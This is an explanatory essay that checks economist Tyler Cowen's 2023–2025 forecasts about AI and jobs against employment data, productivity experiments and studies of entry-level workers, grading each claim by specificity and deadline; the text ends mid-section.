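# Tyler Cowen's 2023–2025 predictions on AI and jobs, checked against the evidence

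## What did Tyler Cowen predict about AI and jobs, and how can it be scored?

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who has taught at George Mason University in Virginia since 1989. He writes the economics blog *Marginal Revolution* with his colleague Alex Tabarrok and has posted there nearly every day since 2003. He used to write a column for Bloomberg and now writes one for The Free Press, an online news and opinion outlet, according to his official Mercatus Center biography, *Tyler Cowen*. From January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he regularly forecast how large language models (LLMs, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) would affect jobs.

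Cowen came to the subject through chess. He explained in Every's *Economist Tyler Cowen Thinks ChatGPT Will Change Your Job* (2024) that seeing a machine play chess convinced him that machines could in time learn many other hard things. In his book *Average Is Over* (2013), he argued that the economy would increasingly reward people who work well with intelligent machines. Much of what he forecast after ChatGPT applies that thesis to newer AI.

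In a 2022 Bloomberg column, *Artificial Intelligence Could Be a Great Equalizer*, Cowen wrote that more AI "does not necessarily mean fewer jobs". He pointed out that before the pandemic Japan and the United States were among the most mechanised societies in the world, and both had full employment. He expected journalists' wages to fall and AI specialists' wages to rise. He also expected poorer people to gain from cheaper goods and seldom lose their jobs to AI, because gardening and similar work is hard to automate or too cheap to be worth automating. But he worried that less educated people might fall behind, because better-educated people tend to be better at retraining. The column is only a starting point, since he wrote it just before ChatGPT brought the technology to the public.

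### Which statements count

Cowen writes and talks so much that a loose selection of his predictions could make his record look either good or bad. Four rules limit which predictions are scored here.

- A claim has to describe the world at some later time, in a way that could turn out false. Advice and proposals are out. In a 2023 lecture that the Iowa State Daily reported, Cowen told writers to "embrace artificial intelligence", and he also said that he did not expect "a net disruption of jobs". The remark about jobs counts. The one about writers is advice.
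- The words have to be Cowen's own. In May 2025 he and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay in The Free Press. The passage about fast, good writing being an obsolete skill is Balwit's, as Cowen made clear when he excerpted the essay in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?*. Paraphrases fail for the same reason. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he argued that April that AI would probably devastate mid-tier software and small-business service companies within five years. That would be one of his boldest forecasts, but the wording is the digest's.
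- The forecast has to come before the data. On 26 August 2025 three Stanford economists released a study of American payroll records, as Gap Letter's *Letter 176* reported. In the November version Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, put the relative fall in employment at 16% for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most open to AI. Anyone who announced in the autumn of 2025 that young workers were losing ground was reading the news.
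- The window runs from January 2023 to December 2025. It shuts out, by a week, an interview that Microsoft's *Economist Tyler Cowen on the positive side of AI negativity* (2026) carries with the date 7 January 2026.

Cowen had not changed his mind on the central claim by 2026. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling a New York audience in May that "AI will not bring mass unemployment," and he repeated the point two days later in *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI* (Cowen, 2026). He may have slightly revised how fast he expected automation to happen. In 2023 he named overseas call centres among the first jobs to go and gave routine back-office work three to five years. In a 2026 interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he expected much fuller automation of call centres "in less than ten years".

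### The dated claims

Several of Cowen's Bloomberg columns circulate mainly as reprints or long quotations, so their dates need checking before any forecast with a deadline can be scored. Cowen (2023) rejected the idea of mass unemployment in *AI is improving faster than most humans realize*. The Jewish World Review's repost of that column is dated 24 January 2023, which fits his expectation in the text that GPT-4 would arrive "possibly in the first half of this year". He sketched the future of his own career the same month in *GPT and my own career trajectory*, on Marginal Revolution.

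The wording of Cowen's forecasts about office work and company size comes from William Blair's *Is This the AI Renaissance?* (2023), an investment firm's podcast of 11 September 2023. He had already written about AI and big business for Bloomberg in May (George Mason University, 2023). Later in September, Cowen (2023) predicted a change in how professors teach. The *Taipei Times* reprinted that column on the 21st, and an American newspaper ran it as *Count on AI changing homework; and instruction*.

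The column on people who work with words can be dated only approximately. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), who is not the Tabarrok who co-writes the blog, quoted it at length in *Practicing my Handwriting in 1439* on 3 February 2024 and called it Cowen's latest, so its five-year and twenty-year periods probably began within a few days of that date. The text of the Every interview appeared on 13 February 2024, but the recording, AI and I's *Economist Tyler Cowen on How ChatGPT Is Changing Your Job* (2024), came out on 24 January. For another Bloomberg column, *AI's effect on the US economy will be wildly uneven*, the reprint gives only the year 2024, so its deadline of "a year or two" could fall anywhere from early 2025 to the end of 2026. The latest claim in the table is a remark that a blogger quoted in *How to use AI for writing* (2025), in March of that year.

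| Date | Venue | Claim | When it can be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Jan 2023 | Cowen, Bloomberg | AI will not "lead to mass unemployment" | No end date; first check at the end of 2025 |
| Jan 2023 | Marginal Revolution | Well-known writers can "ride it out" until a generation has passed | Decades; early signs by 2025 |
| 2023 | Lecture, Iowa State Daily | No "net disruption of jobs"; overseas call centres and back-office support go first | No end date; first check at the end of 2025 |
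| 11 Sept 2023 | William Blair podcast | "Many large business firms will become much smaller" in staff | No end date |
| 11 Sept 2023 | William Blair podcast | Workers doing routine word or back-office tasks have a "really quite high" chance of losing the job in three to five years | Sept 2026 to Sept 2028 |
| Sept 2023 | Cowen, Bloomberg | Teaching shifts toward "inspiration, charisma, mentoring" | No end date |
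| 24 Jan 2024 | AI and I; text in Every | AI equalises in the short term; later the talented gain most | Short term by the end of 2025; the rest undated |
| About 1 Feb 2024 | Bloomberg, in Tabarrok | Writing well "won't be as valuable a skill five years from now" | Early 2029 |
| About 1 Feb 2024 | Bloomberg, in Tabarrok | "Not hard to imagine" a skilled carpenter with better prospects than an articulate lawyer in under 20 years | Early 2044 |
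| 2024 | Cowen, Bloomberg | Programming consultancies that fall behind on AI will be gone "in a year or two" | Early 2025 to end of 2026 |
| 2024 | Cowen, Bloomberg | Professors may not fully adopt AI in their teaching until "an entire generation" of them has retired | Decades; fast adoption would refute it sooner |
| By March 2025 | Remark in *How to use AI for writing* | A person's human network "could be 50x more valuable" | Never, without a measure of value |

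Only four of the twelve predictions have a deadline in years, and none has a probability. The boldest of them, about the carpenter and the lawyer, is also the most hedged.

Cowen's predictions about who loses have changed more than his predictions about how many jobs survive. In 2022 he feared for the less educated. By September 2023 he thought the most likely winners within a country were carpenters, gardeners and other working-class people with skills AI can't mimic, and the most likely losers were people who work with words. He would not say whether measured income inequality would rise or fall. Four months later he expected AI to help weaker performers first and the most talented in the long run. These predictions can be reconciled because they concern different groups and periods. But naming several groups of losers makes it likely that he will be right about at least one, so each prediction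 should be scored separately, by its own wording and date.

### How one tool can add or remove jobs

Clive Crook writes in *Humans can decide whether AI kills or creates jobs* that economists keep asking whether AI will complement labour or substitute for it. AI complements a worker when using it raises the value of that worker's labour. It displaces workers when it does tasks that people were paid for and employers end up with fewer people doing them. Some arithmetic shows how close these two outcomes can be.

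Take a translation agency with 100 translators who each finish 100 pages a week, so 10,000 pages in all. An AI tool raises output per translator by 25%, to 125 pages. What happens to headcount depends on how many more pages customers buy:

- If they buy 10% more, the agency needs 11,000 / 125 = 88 translators. As a ratio, 1.10 / 1.25 = 0.88, a fall of 12%.
- If they buy 40% more, it needs 14,000 / 125 = 112 translators. The ratio is 1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12, a rise of 12%.

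Employment stays the same when sales grow as fast as output per worker, here 25%. Higher output per worker affects sales through price. Suppose wages stay the same, labour is the agency's only cost and it passes on every saving. The price of a page then falls by 20%, because 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. The price elasticity of demand, written ε, measures how strongly customers respond. If it is constant, headcount is multiplied by 1.25^(ε − 1). With the same tool, an elasticity of 1 leaves headcount unchanged, about 0.43 gives the 12% cut, and about 1.5 gives the 12% rise.

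So a study showing that AI makes workers faster does not show whether it reduces employment. In the first case, 12 people have gone, though the 88 who remain may be more valuable than before. Tabarrok gives the example of farming, where mechanisation made farmers vastly more productive and their number dwindled. One firm's announcement is not enough evidence either, because total employment also depends on how many people other employers hire. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) opens with Jack Dorsey's statement in February 2026 that his company Block would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI tools. To keep Block's output level, each remaining worker would have to produce at least two-thirds more.

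AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up, so the translators are equally exposed whether 12 of them leave or 12 new ones join. Entry-level workers are people in the first years of their careers, and researchers usually define them as people aged 22 to 25 or recent graduates. A relative decline is a fall in one group's employment compared with another's. If jobs for young workers grow by 2% while jobs for older workers grow by 10%, young workers' employment has fallen by about 7% relative to older workers' (1.02 / 1.10 ≈ 0.93), even though it grew. Adoption is the share of people or firms using AI, and it depends heavily on the definition of use. Counting anyone who tried AI once in a year gives a far higher figure than counting only daily users.

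The most important idea for understanding Cowen is the bottleneck, a slow or scarce part of the economy that limits what better AI can achieve. His 2024 column on uneven effects separated firms that can quickly go out of business, such as programming consultancies and media companies, from institutions that can hardly fail, including much of government, education, health care and the nonprofit sector. Competition forces the firms to adopt AI, but people in the other institutions, such as tenured professors, can ignore it. He can therefore predict both upheaval for programmers and no mass unemployment, and slow adoption was part of his forecast from the start.

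### Tests and verdicts

Another optimist, who wrote *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) for ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, made a prediction that is easy to score. He made a public ten-year bet that by June 2025 labour force participation would be above 60% and unemployment below 7.5%. He won, but he would clearly have lost if unemployment had been 8%.

Cowen put no such number on "mass unemployment." The 7.5% line can be used to test his claim, but only imperfectly. Ordinary recessions have pushed American unemployment past that level, so a breach would count against him only if AI had plausibly caused it. His forecast about routine office work also needs interpreting. "Really quite high" must mean at least more likely than not, which implies that most such jobs will disappear by September 2028. If only a tenth of them do, he will have been wrong about the scale,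 and the forecast fails even if he was right about the direction.

Three tests apply to each claim. Did it come true? Was it specific enough to fail? Did it beat the baseline forecast, meaning what someone would have predicted by assuming that things go on as before? The answers lead to one of five verdicts:

- Held up: the claim was specific enough and events matched it.
- Partly held up: a substantial part came true, such as the direction but not the size or the timing.
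- Failed: the deadline passed, or the evidence became clear enough, and events went the other way.
- Not yet due: the deadline lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter early.
- Too vague to score: no plausible outcome would have counted against it.

The baseline test affects how much credit a correct claim deserves, but not the verdict on the claim. In January 2023, a person with no views on AI would also have said that mass unemployment was unlikely, because centuries of automation had not produced it. Cowen had relied on that history himself the year before. He deserves some credit for being right, mainly relative to people who were predicting the opposite. An unhedged forecast that carpenters would have better prospects than lawyers would deserve far more credit if correct, because that would be a much bigger break with the past.

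Each prediction is judged first on the evidence up to the end of 2025, and then again with the evidence from 2026. The fixed date ensures that every claim is checked against data from the same period and that later events don't affect the judgement of what Cowen had got right by then. The update is needed because AI improved quickly in 2026 and some of his deadlines arrived that year. The three-to-five-year window for routine office jobs opened in September 2026, and the last possible deadline for the programming consultancies falls at the end of December.

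## Was he right that AI would not cause mass unemployment?

Cowen made his main forecast about jobs in one sentence of a January 2023 column that is mostly about how fast AI improves. He rejected the idea that AI would cause mass unemployment and predicted "an enduring competitive and learning advantage" for the people and institutions able to use it. He also warned that "many people are in for a shock", and gave the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became the best chess player in history after about four hours of playing itself. He expected language models to improve more slowly than that, but in leaps, and declined to predict a rate.

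Cowen's forecast that AI would not cause mass unemployment is separate from his forecast that it would help the people who use it. AI could leave total employment unchanged and still do little for its users, or it could help them so much that others lose their jobs. Cowen combined the two ideas on Microsoft's WorkLab podcast, where he said that the threat to most American jobs is another person who uses AI better. Microsoft published the episode a week after the window closed, so the remark can explain his view but doesn't count towards his score. The remark is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if one person with AI takes over the work of two, the colleague who leaves has lost out to both a person and AI.

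### Why he expected slow change

Cowen (2025) set out his reasoning in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, published in February 2025. Much of it came from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded at a conference in 2024 and released on 9 January 2025 as *Tyler Cowen — The #1 bottleneck to AI progress is humans*.

The argument starts with the cost disease that the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying such services, sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of the economy. The better AI works in other sectors, the stronger this tendency becomes.

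Cowen then argued that these sectors would adopt AI late. He told Patel that government consumption was perhaps 18% of the US economy, health care almost 20% and education 6 or 7%, and that nonprofits brought the total to about half. These figures were guesses, and the categories overlap, since public schools belong to both government and education. He said it would take about 30 years to replace institutions that fail to use AI.

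Finally, he argued that better AI makes other bottlenecks matter more. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, approval by the Food and Drug Administration becomes the constraint. In an interview with *The Economist*, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, he named energy, regulation, data and "institutional sluggishness" as limits that would matter more as AI improved. He also used the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the whole team's productivity, and expected that performer to soon be the human.

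Cowen therefore guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. (A summary of a July 2025 interview gives half a point per quarter, but his own post gives it per year.) If the slow half of the economy gains nothing, the fast half has to grow one point faster to produce that average. For the whole economy to grow by 20% a year, the figure Patel asked about, the fast half would have to grow by 38% while the slow half grew by 2%. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% makes the economy about 16% larger after 30 years ((1.025 / 1.02)^30 ≈ 1.16). Cowen said the extra growth would "transform the entire world" over 30 or 40 years, which is a strong claim for a gain of about 16%.

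The post is about growth and doesn't mention unemployment, so its implications for jobs have to be estimated. If the whole half point came from workers producing more, employers could make the same output each year with 0.5% fewer people, or about 800,000 of the roughly 164 million Americans in work. This assumes customers buy nothing extra. For comparison, American employers hire about five million people in an ordinary month. In the late 1990s, productivity growth rose by about a full point, and unemployment fell to around 4%.

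But slow growth does not guarantee jobs. If firms replaced people with AI that was only slightly cheaper, and those people stayed out of work, the economy would have both low growth and high unemployment. The O-ring argument does not guarantee jobs either. An indispensable person becomes more valuable as the AI they work with improves, but an employer has good reason to drop the weakest member of a team if the team can do without them. Human bottlenecks protect jobs only where the law, customers or the work itself require a person.

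### Could AI take the next job too?

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a limited supply of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop 1,000 times as many. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a wider problem. When an economy gains a great deal of intelligence, he said, the other inputs become the constraint, so each further unit of intelligence is worth less. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

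Patel then asked what would happen if the world's labour force doubled. Cowen expected energy use to double over time but was not sure that growth would change noticeably. Those answers are hard to reconcile, because energy use is unlikely to double without a large rise in output. Cowen probably underrates how much a very large supply of capable AI workers would add to output, even if he is right about the next few years.

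Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and one of Cowen's most persistent critics on AI and growth, agreed with him about jobs in the near term. In *AI #102* (February 2025), he expected "mostly full employment" if AI stayed at its level at the time or advanced somewhat beyond it. But he thought AI would almost certainly go further, and would then take a worker's current job, the job that would have replaced it, and the one after that.

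Farm workers found jobs in factories and offices because tractors couldn't do that work. An AI that learned new tasks faster than people do could also take the new jobs, which is a serious problem for arguments that rely on history. Cowen's bottlenecks would delay this without ruling it out. According to TBPN Digest, he also argued in July 2025 that most jobs involve the physical world and that robotics remained far off, but that too is an argument about timing. Employment data up to 2025 can test his forecast for those years, but not what would happen if AI became able to do nearly everything.

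### Employment up to the end of 2025

The official US unemployment rate was 3.4% in January 2023 and 4.4% in December 2025, and it never came near the 7.5% line. Payroll employment grew by over three million over the period, although hiring had nearly stalled by 2025. Cowen's prediction that AI would not cause mass unemployment therefore held up, as did his 2023 remark that he expected no "net disruption of jobs", if that means no net loss.

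Total employment could stay steady even if many workers moved between occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, checked for this in October 2025 using monthly household surveys. It calculated what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of an earlier date. If clerks fall from 10% to 8% of workers and nurses rise from 5% to 7%, for instance, the share is 2%. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix had shifted only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The measure can't detect changes within an occupation, such as a law firm keeping its partners but no longer hiring juniors.

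Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark and matched their answers to government records of hours and earnings, according to *The Bottom Rung*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations exposed to AI. Adopting AI had close to zero effect on either hours or earnings. In their 2025 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than about 1%, and users reported saving only about 3% of their working time.

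Their result supports Cowen's first forecast and counts somewhat against his second. If using AI gave workers a competitive advantage, it should eventually raise their pay, and by 2024 it had not. But Cowen predicted an "enduring" advantage, and two years is too short a period to settle that forecast. The study also covers only chatbots in one country with a strong labour market, before AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were common at work. Because it compares users with non-users, it would miss any effect that was the same for both groups.

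American research from 2026 points the same way. Johnston and Makridis compared each local industry with the same industry in other states, as one of them explains in the Foundation for American Innovation article. Where AI exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher. This resembles the example of the translation agency whose customers buy enough extra pages to create jobs. But exposure doesn't measure how firms used AI, and exposed industries may have been growing for other reasons.

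### Many users, little use

The effects may have been this small partly because most workers didn't use AI much. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2025, 45% of American employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 10% used it daily.

Adoption by firms looked lower still. In autumn 2025, about a tenth of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. That figure isn't directly comparable with Gallup's, because employees can use a chatbot without their employer adopting one. A shop with three staff also counts as much as a bank in the Census figure.

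Generative AI nonetheless spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to research described in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Cowen had expected AI to spread faster than electricity, which he noted arguably took up to 40 years. Rapid uptake and light use fit his account well, but they also make 2023–2025 an easy test of his forecast, because few employers had yet tried to run their business with far fewer people.

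### Does AI make workers more productive?

Most experiments on whether AI complements workers measure how much the workers produce. As the translation agency example showed, that isn't enough to tell what happens to their jobs.

Early results were favourable. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks and found that those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and produced better work.

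The main contrary result came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

Cowen thought the study should be discarded. According to TBPN Digest, he objected that the study had only 16 data points and that the one participant with earlier AI experience had become more productive. He added that evidence from the marketplace overwhelmingly favoured AI, and that AI had halved his own preparation time for podcasts.

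His criticism is partly fair. Sixteen people are too few to represent programmers in general, and experts working on familiar code have less to gain from AI than most. But METR randomised 246 tasks, so the comparison rests on far more than 16 observations. Most participants had also used AI chatbots before, though nearly all lacked long experience with Cursor, the main coding tool in the trial. One experienced Cursor user is not enough to show what experience would do for the others. Cowen's podcast example is weak evidence too, since METR's programmers were just as sure that they had saved time.

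Later results were closer to his view. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up in which returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither estimate ruled out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the experiment that they were no longer willing to do without AI. The earlier slowdown was real for the programmers studied, using early-2025 tools, but Cowen was right not to generalise from it.

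### Who gains most?

In early 2024 Cowen guessed that AI would first be "an equalizer of sorts". In the Every interview he gave the example that ChatGPT would help applicants who struggle to write a college essay far more than it would help the smartest students. He thought the economy would later reward "some kind of hyped-up executive function", the ability to think up projects and direct AI tools to carry them out.

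The first half matches the customer-support study, in which novices and less skilled agents improved by 34% and the most experienced agents hardly improved. Noy and Zhang also found that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. But both teams had published by the summer of 2023, so Cowen was largely repeating known results.

The pattern wasn't universal, either. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the stronger performers did about 15% better and the weaker ones about 8% worse. A business owner has to judge which advice to follow, while a support agent can copy a suggested reply. This looks like an early case, in one kind of work, of what Cowen predicted for the long run. Helping novices do a task also doesn't necessarily get them hired, as the payroll evidence on young workers suggests. Cowen's short-term guess partly held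 up, though he deserves little credit for foresight, and it is too early to judge his long-term prediction.

### Amodei's warning and the evidence from 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made almost the opposite forecast in May 2025. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). He hedged with "could," but he gave a number and a time limit, so his warning is much easier to test than Cowen's reassurance.

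In June 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.2%. Amodei's lower figure would require about ten million more Americans to be out of work by 2030. No such rise had begun, but the word "wrong" in the headline is premature. Amodei has also changed his position. In May 2026 he suggested that people whose jobs were 90% automated would do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and in June he again warned of lasting job losses.

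That July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market. Workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had not seen unemployment rise faster than less exposed workers had. No occupation in the Labor Department's database had all of its tasks covered by Claude. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He works for a company that sells AI, but his view contradicted that of its chief executive.

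McCrory's comparison leaves out graduates who have never worked, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. This omission matters because recent graduates used to be less likely to be unemployed than the average American worker and are now about a third more likely, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

This is a bad sign for Cowen's general optimism, but it doesn't disprove his forecast, because the overall unemployment rate of 4.2% includes unemployed graduates. AI is also not certain to be the cause, as the same article mentions remote work and the after-effects of pandemic isolation as other possible explanations.

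By 2026, Cowen was emphasizing disruption more. In the New York keynote that Lichtenberg reported in May, he denied that AI would cause mass unemployment, then added, "But it will change most jobs." He still forecast growth of 2.5% instead of 2% and estimated that 40% to 50% of the economy would be very slow to adjust. He named lawyers, consultants and finance partners among the likely losers and argued that losing status would hurt them more than losing income.

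### How much credit does he deserve?

Cowen's forecast matched the baseline in January 2023, which was reasonable because predictions that machines would soon replace workers had a poor record. Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, according to Chicago Booth Review. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who are now in short supply. AI has taken over some of their tasks, but radiologists still have to weigh scans against patients' histories, judge urgency and sign off reports.

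Cowen could improve only slightly on that baseline under the Brier score, a common way of grading forecasts. The score is the square of the gap between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who followed the baseline and gave, say, a 95% chance that AI would not cause mass unemployment by the end of 2025 would have scored 0.05² = 0.0025. Cowen gave no probability, but even complete certainty would have improved on this by only 0.0025. Someone who thought the chances were even would have scored 0.25, a hundred times the baseline's score.

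Cowen deserves somewhat more credit because he predicted startling AI progress as well as no mass unemployment, and both predictions were right through 2025. In 2023, many people who expected no job crisis also thought that language models were overrated, while many who expected rapid progress feared for employment. The verdict through 2025 is "held up", and the evidence from 2026 doesn't change it. But he set no end date, and his forecast will be tested harder once employers use AI for whole jobs instead of occasional tasks.

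## Have entry-level and knowledge workers lost out?

Total employment can hold steady while particular groups lose work. In a Bloomberg column that he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *What are the actual dangers of advanced AI?* (2024), Cowen wrote that the group most likely to lose out was the "wordcel" class, internet slang for people who make their living from words. He predicted that AI would displace many of these workers, reduce their pay or leave them with less influence. He added that writing well "won't be as valuable a skill five years from now" and that knowing several languages would also be less useful.

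Cowen posted the excerpt in January 2024, so the deadline is January 2029 for his claim about writing and January 2044 for his claim about the carpenter and the lawyer. He wrote that the carpenter would be "seen to have" better prospects, so a poll of school-leavers might test that claim better than pay data. The displacement claim has no deadline and would be true if workers lost jobs, pay or influence. This section counts only lost jobs and lower pay, because influence is too hard to measure for anyone to show that it hasn't fallen.

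None of the twelve dated predictions is specifically about entry-level workers. Cowen did discuss young workers in *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*, but his remarks don't count as a forecast because the column appeared on 24 May 2026, nine months after the Stanford payroll study came out. He knew of the study early, since he linked to a thread by one of its authors in August 2025 (New Savanna, 2025).

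### What the payroll records show

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The August 2026 version of their study covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists ranked occupations by an exposure score based on GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task. They split the ranking into five groups and tracked headcount by age in each from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

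In the first version, from August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The decline is relative to employment in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 13% of the exposed jobs vanished. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and another 1,000 in other jobs. If the first group stays at 1,000 and the second grows to 1,150, the relative decline is 13% (1,000 / 1,150 ≈ 0.87), even though no jobs were lost.

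Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Growth in the other groups offset most of the loss, so total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

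The August 2025 figure of 13% and the November 2025 figure of 16% come from regressions that remove shocks affecting a whole firm, while the August 2026 figure of 19% is a simple comparison of headcounts, so the three should not be read as one series. On the simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young workers left or lost exposed jobs at a rising rate. Base pay grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations, but the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares.

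Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to it from those where users mostly work through tasks with it. Among the youngest workers, a one-standard-deviation rise in handing tasks over was associated with about 10% lower employment growth. Working through tasks with Claude was associated with slightly higher employment for workers over 40. Cowen had expected AI to complement some people and displace others, but his dated forecasts sorted them by type of work and talent, not by age.

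### Is AI the cause?

In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, looked for the same damage in the government's monthly household survey and found almost none. They used five measures of AI exposure. On their main measure, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, compared with 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or move to less exposed occupations. On two of the five measures, exposed workers did slightly worse than the rest, by 0.2 and 0.3 points.

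Those figures cover all ages, but Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found a similar pattern among the young. Since June 2023, unemployment had risen most for young workers in the occupations least exposed to AI, such as construction and fitness training. Rogé Karma reported this in an Atlantic article, *The job market for young people is brutal. Is AI to blame?*.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The Stanford team didn't find general displacement either, and Eckhardt and Goldschlag's figures by occupation, like McCrory's, leave out graduates who have never worked. In a Dallas Fed study, *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found that the drop came less from layoffs than from fewer people moving straight into these jobs from outside the workforce. The household survey is also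 much smaller than ADP's records, as Brookings pointed out, so it provides little evidence about young people in particular occupations.

A result from Goldschlag and his colleague Adam Ozimek is harder to explain away. In Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, they argued for measuring the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who have a job, because the unemployment rate falls when discouraged people stop looking for work. Karma reported that on a similar measure, excluding full-time students, young people without degrees have fared even worse than graduates since 2023. Chatbots are unlikely to have caused that, so something else must have weakened the job market for young people in general.

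The New York Fed's figures for recent graduates are ambiguous too. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.7% in June 2026, against 4.1% for all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). In the 1990s and early 2000s, recent graduates usually had the lower rate (Conversable Economist, 2026). But The Atlantic's *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market* had already reported a graduate rate of 5.8% in April 2025, and the rate barely changed over the next year even though AI improved a great deal.

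**Interest rates and over-hiring.** The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) objected in *The Trouble with Timing* that almost half of the fall had happened by June 2023, too soon for AI to be the main cause. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they blamed the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than five percentage points from March 2022. A related explanation is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring.

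The Stanford economists replied to both points. Their results changed little when they left out computer occupations or technology firms. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The adjustment is imperfect, because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

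In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded part of the timing argument. They reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the decline became significant only in 2024 once they removed changes affecting whole firms. They attributed the earlier fall at least partly to other causes.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is closer to the truth if that share reflects pandemic damage to schooling. But if it mainly reflects textbook knowledge that AI can reproduce, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and understates the gap.

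ADP's records may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 and 21 points. The result is therefore more convincing for office work than for the whole economy.

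Estimates of the causes differ widely. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes a third of the rise in young workers' unemployment to AI-related demand. The Daily Upside reported that New York Fed researchers attributed 64% of the rise among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, which makes new staff harder to train. The two estimates cover different groups, so they can't be added together. AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring of young office workers, mainly since 2024, but not the wider weakness in jobs for young people.

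### Why hire fewer of the people AI helps most?

Novices gained most from AI in the customer-support study, but firms could still hire fewer of them. When each worker produces more, an employer can need fewer workers, as with the translation agency.

A support desk that must answer 1,000 queries a week might have ten experienced agents who answer 60 each and ten novices who answer 40 each. If AI raises each novice's output by 34%, as in that study, to about 54 queries, eight novices can do the work of ten. The manager can then cut two novice jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the next two novices who leave.

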